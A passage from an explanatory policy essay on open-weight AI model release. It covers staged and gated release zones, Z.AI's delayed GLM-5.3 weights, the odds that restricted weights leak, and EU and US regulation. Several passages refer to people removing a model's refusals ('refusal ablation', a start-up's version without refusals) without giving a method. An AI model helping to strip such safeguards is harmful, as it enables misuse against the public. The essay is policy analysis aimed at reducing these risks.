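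The economic benefits are harder to measure. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national income in the long run. They acknowledge that there are few studies of open-weight models, which may not bring comparable gains.

People who favour open release can point out that one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar model a month later. They would rather invest in defences that work against any model. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends some of these, including faster repair of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but it also calls for developers to test for worst-case misuse before release.

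Downstream action works better when the harm has to pass a point where somebody can stop it. A person who wants to make a virus may need to order DNA from a company that can check the order, but someone who makes sexual images of a classmate on a home computer passes no such point until the images spread. Downstream action also takes time to organise. Özcan and colleagues argue that, because models are improving quickly, the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open release is safe.

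### Staged and gated release

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing the weights at once and never publishing them. Tse and colleagues divide releases into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits access or keeps the model hosted |
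| Red | The model crosses a line in a particular area of harm | Suspends the release |

The condition for the green zone takes altered copies into account, so a model can't qualify just because the released version refuses harmful requests. The yellow zone is harder to handle, because most of the measures that make its risks tolerable stop working once the weights are public. A model should leave that zone only if something has changed, such as the state of the defences or the results of further tests.

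Z.AI, which helped write the framework, had already staged the release of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it delayed the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying weights. (Wagner works for Concordia AI, the framework's other author.)

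The delay gave some defenders a short head start. But Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release, and by the end of the month a start-up was offering a version without refusals. The GLM-5.3 model card lists many capability scores but no test of the model with its safeguards removed. Z.AI may have run one privately, but outsiders can't tell. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would significantly speed up cyberattacks. OpenAI competes with Z.AI, though the warning is consistent with the model's scores.

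Developers can also add stages in between. Thinking Machines suggests starting with monitored access to a hosted model, then letting vetted defenders fine-tune it and giving vetted safety researchers access to its internals. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model get many of the benefits of open weights, while the company can still watch for misuse and close accounts. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. The suggestion is still sound, as long as the company checks what customers train the model to do.

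Developers could instead give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes, an option that the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* raises for advanced models. This makes misuse by the recipients less likely, but a single leak defeats the restriction. If 500 recipients each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 39%.

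Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Researchers outside the chosen group have to wait, and a small hospital or a university in a poor country is less likely to be chosen than a large security company. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put open models 3 to 12 months behind the best, so holding one back for three months could double its lag. Hidden flaws may also take longer to find when fewer people can look for them. These drawbacks are modest for a delay of two weeks but could be serious for a delay of a year, particularly if other developers don't wait.

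### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to Tse and colleagues, the code says that developers of the highest-risk models, including open ones, should evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect their systems against attack. Özcan and colleagues add that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code puts more weight on safeguards before release and on documentation of the risks for later users.

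Someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough measure, guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 count an alteration as significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Refusal ablation involves no training, so it would never count by that measure, even when it changes the risk considerably. The measure is only indicative, but a hobbyist who publishes an ablated copy probably has no developer's duties under these rules.

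In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government testing of leading models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the scheme would exclude open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the plan who expected it to cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, noted that the White House had no plans to publish the details.

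This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The developer of a closed model can still correct it after release, but a check before release is the last chance to stop an open one. The government tests some open models outside the scheme, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but those tests gave it no power over their release.

State laws focus on the largest developers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose their own tests. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it can apply to open weights. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws could lead a large developer to describe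 how it tests for tampering, but they don't apply to a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals or a user who downloads the modified model.

Stricter rules would face practical and legal limits. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points. U.S. courts may also have to decide whether publishing weights is a form of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers that question open but still recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections.
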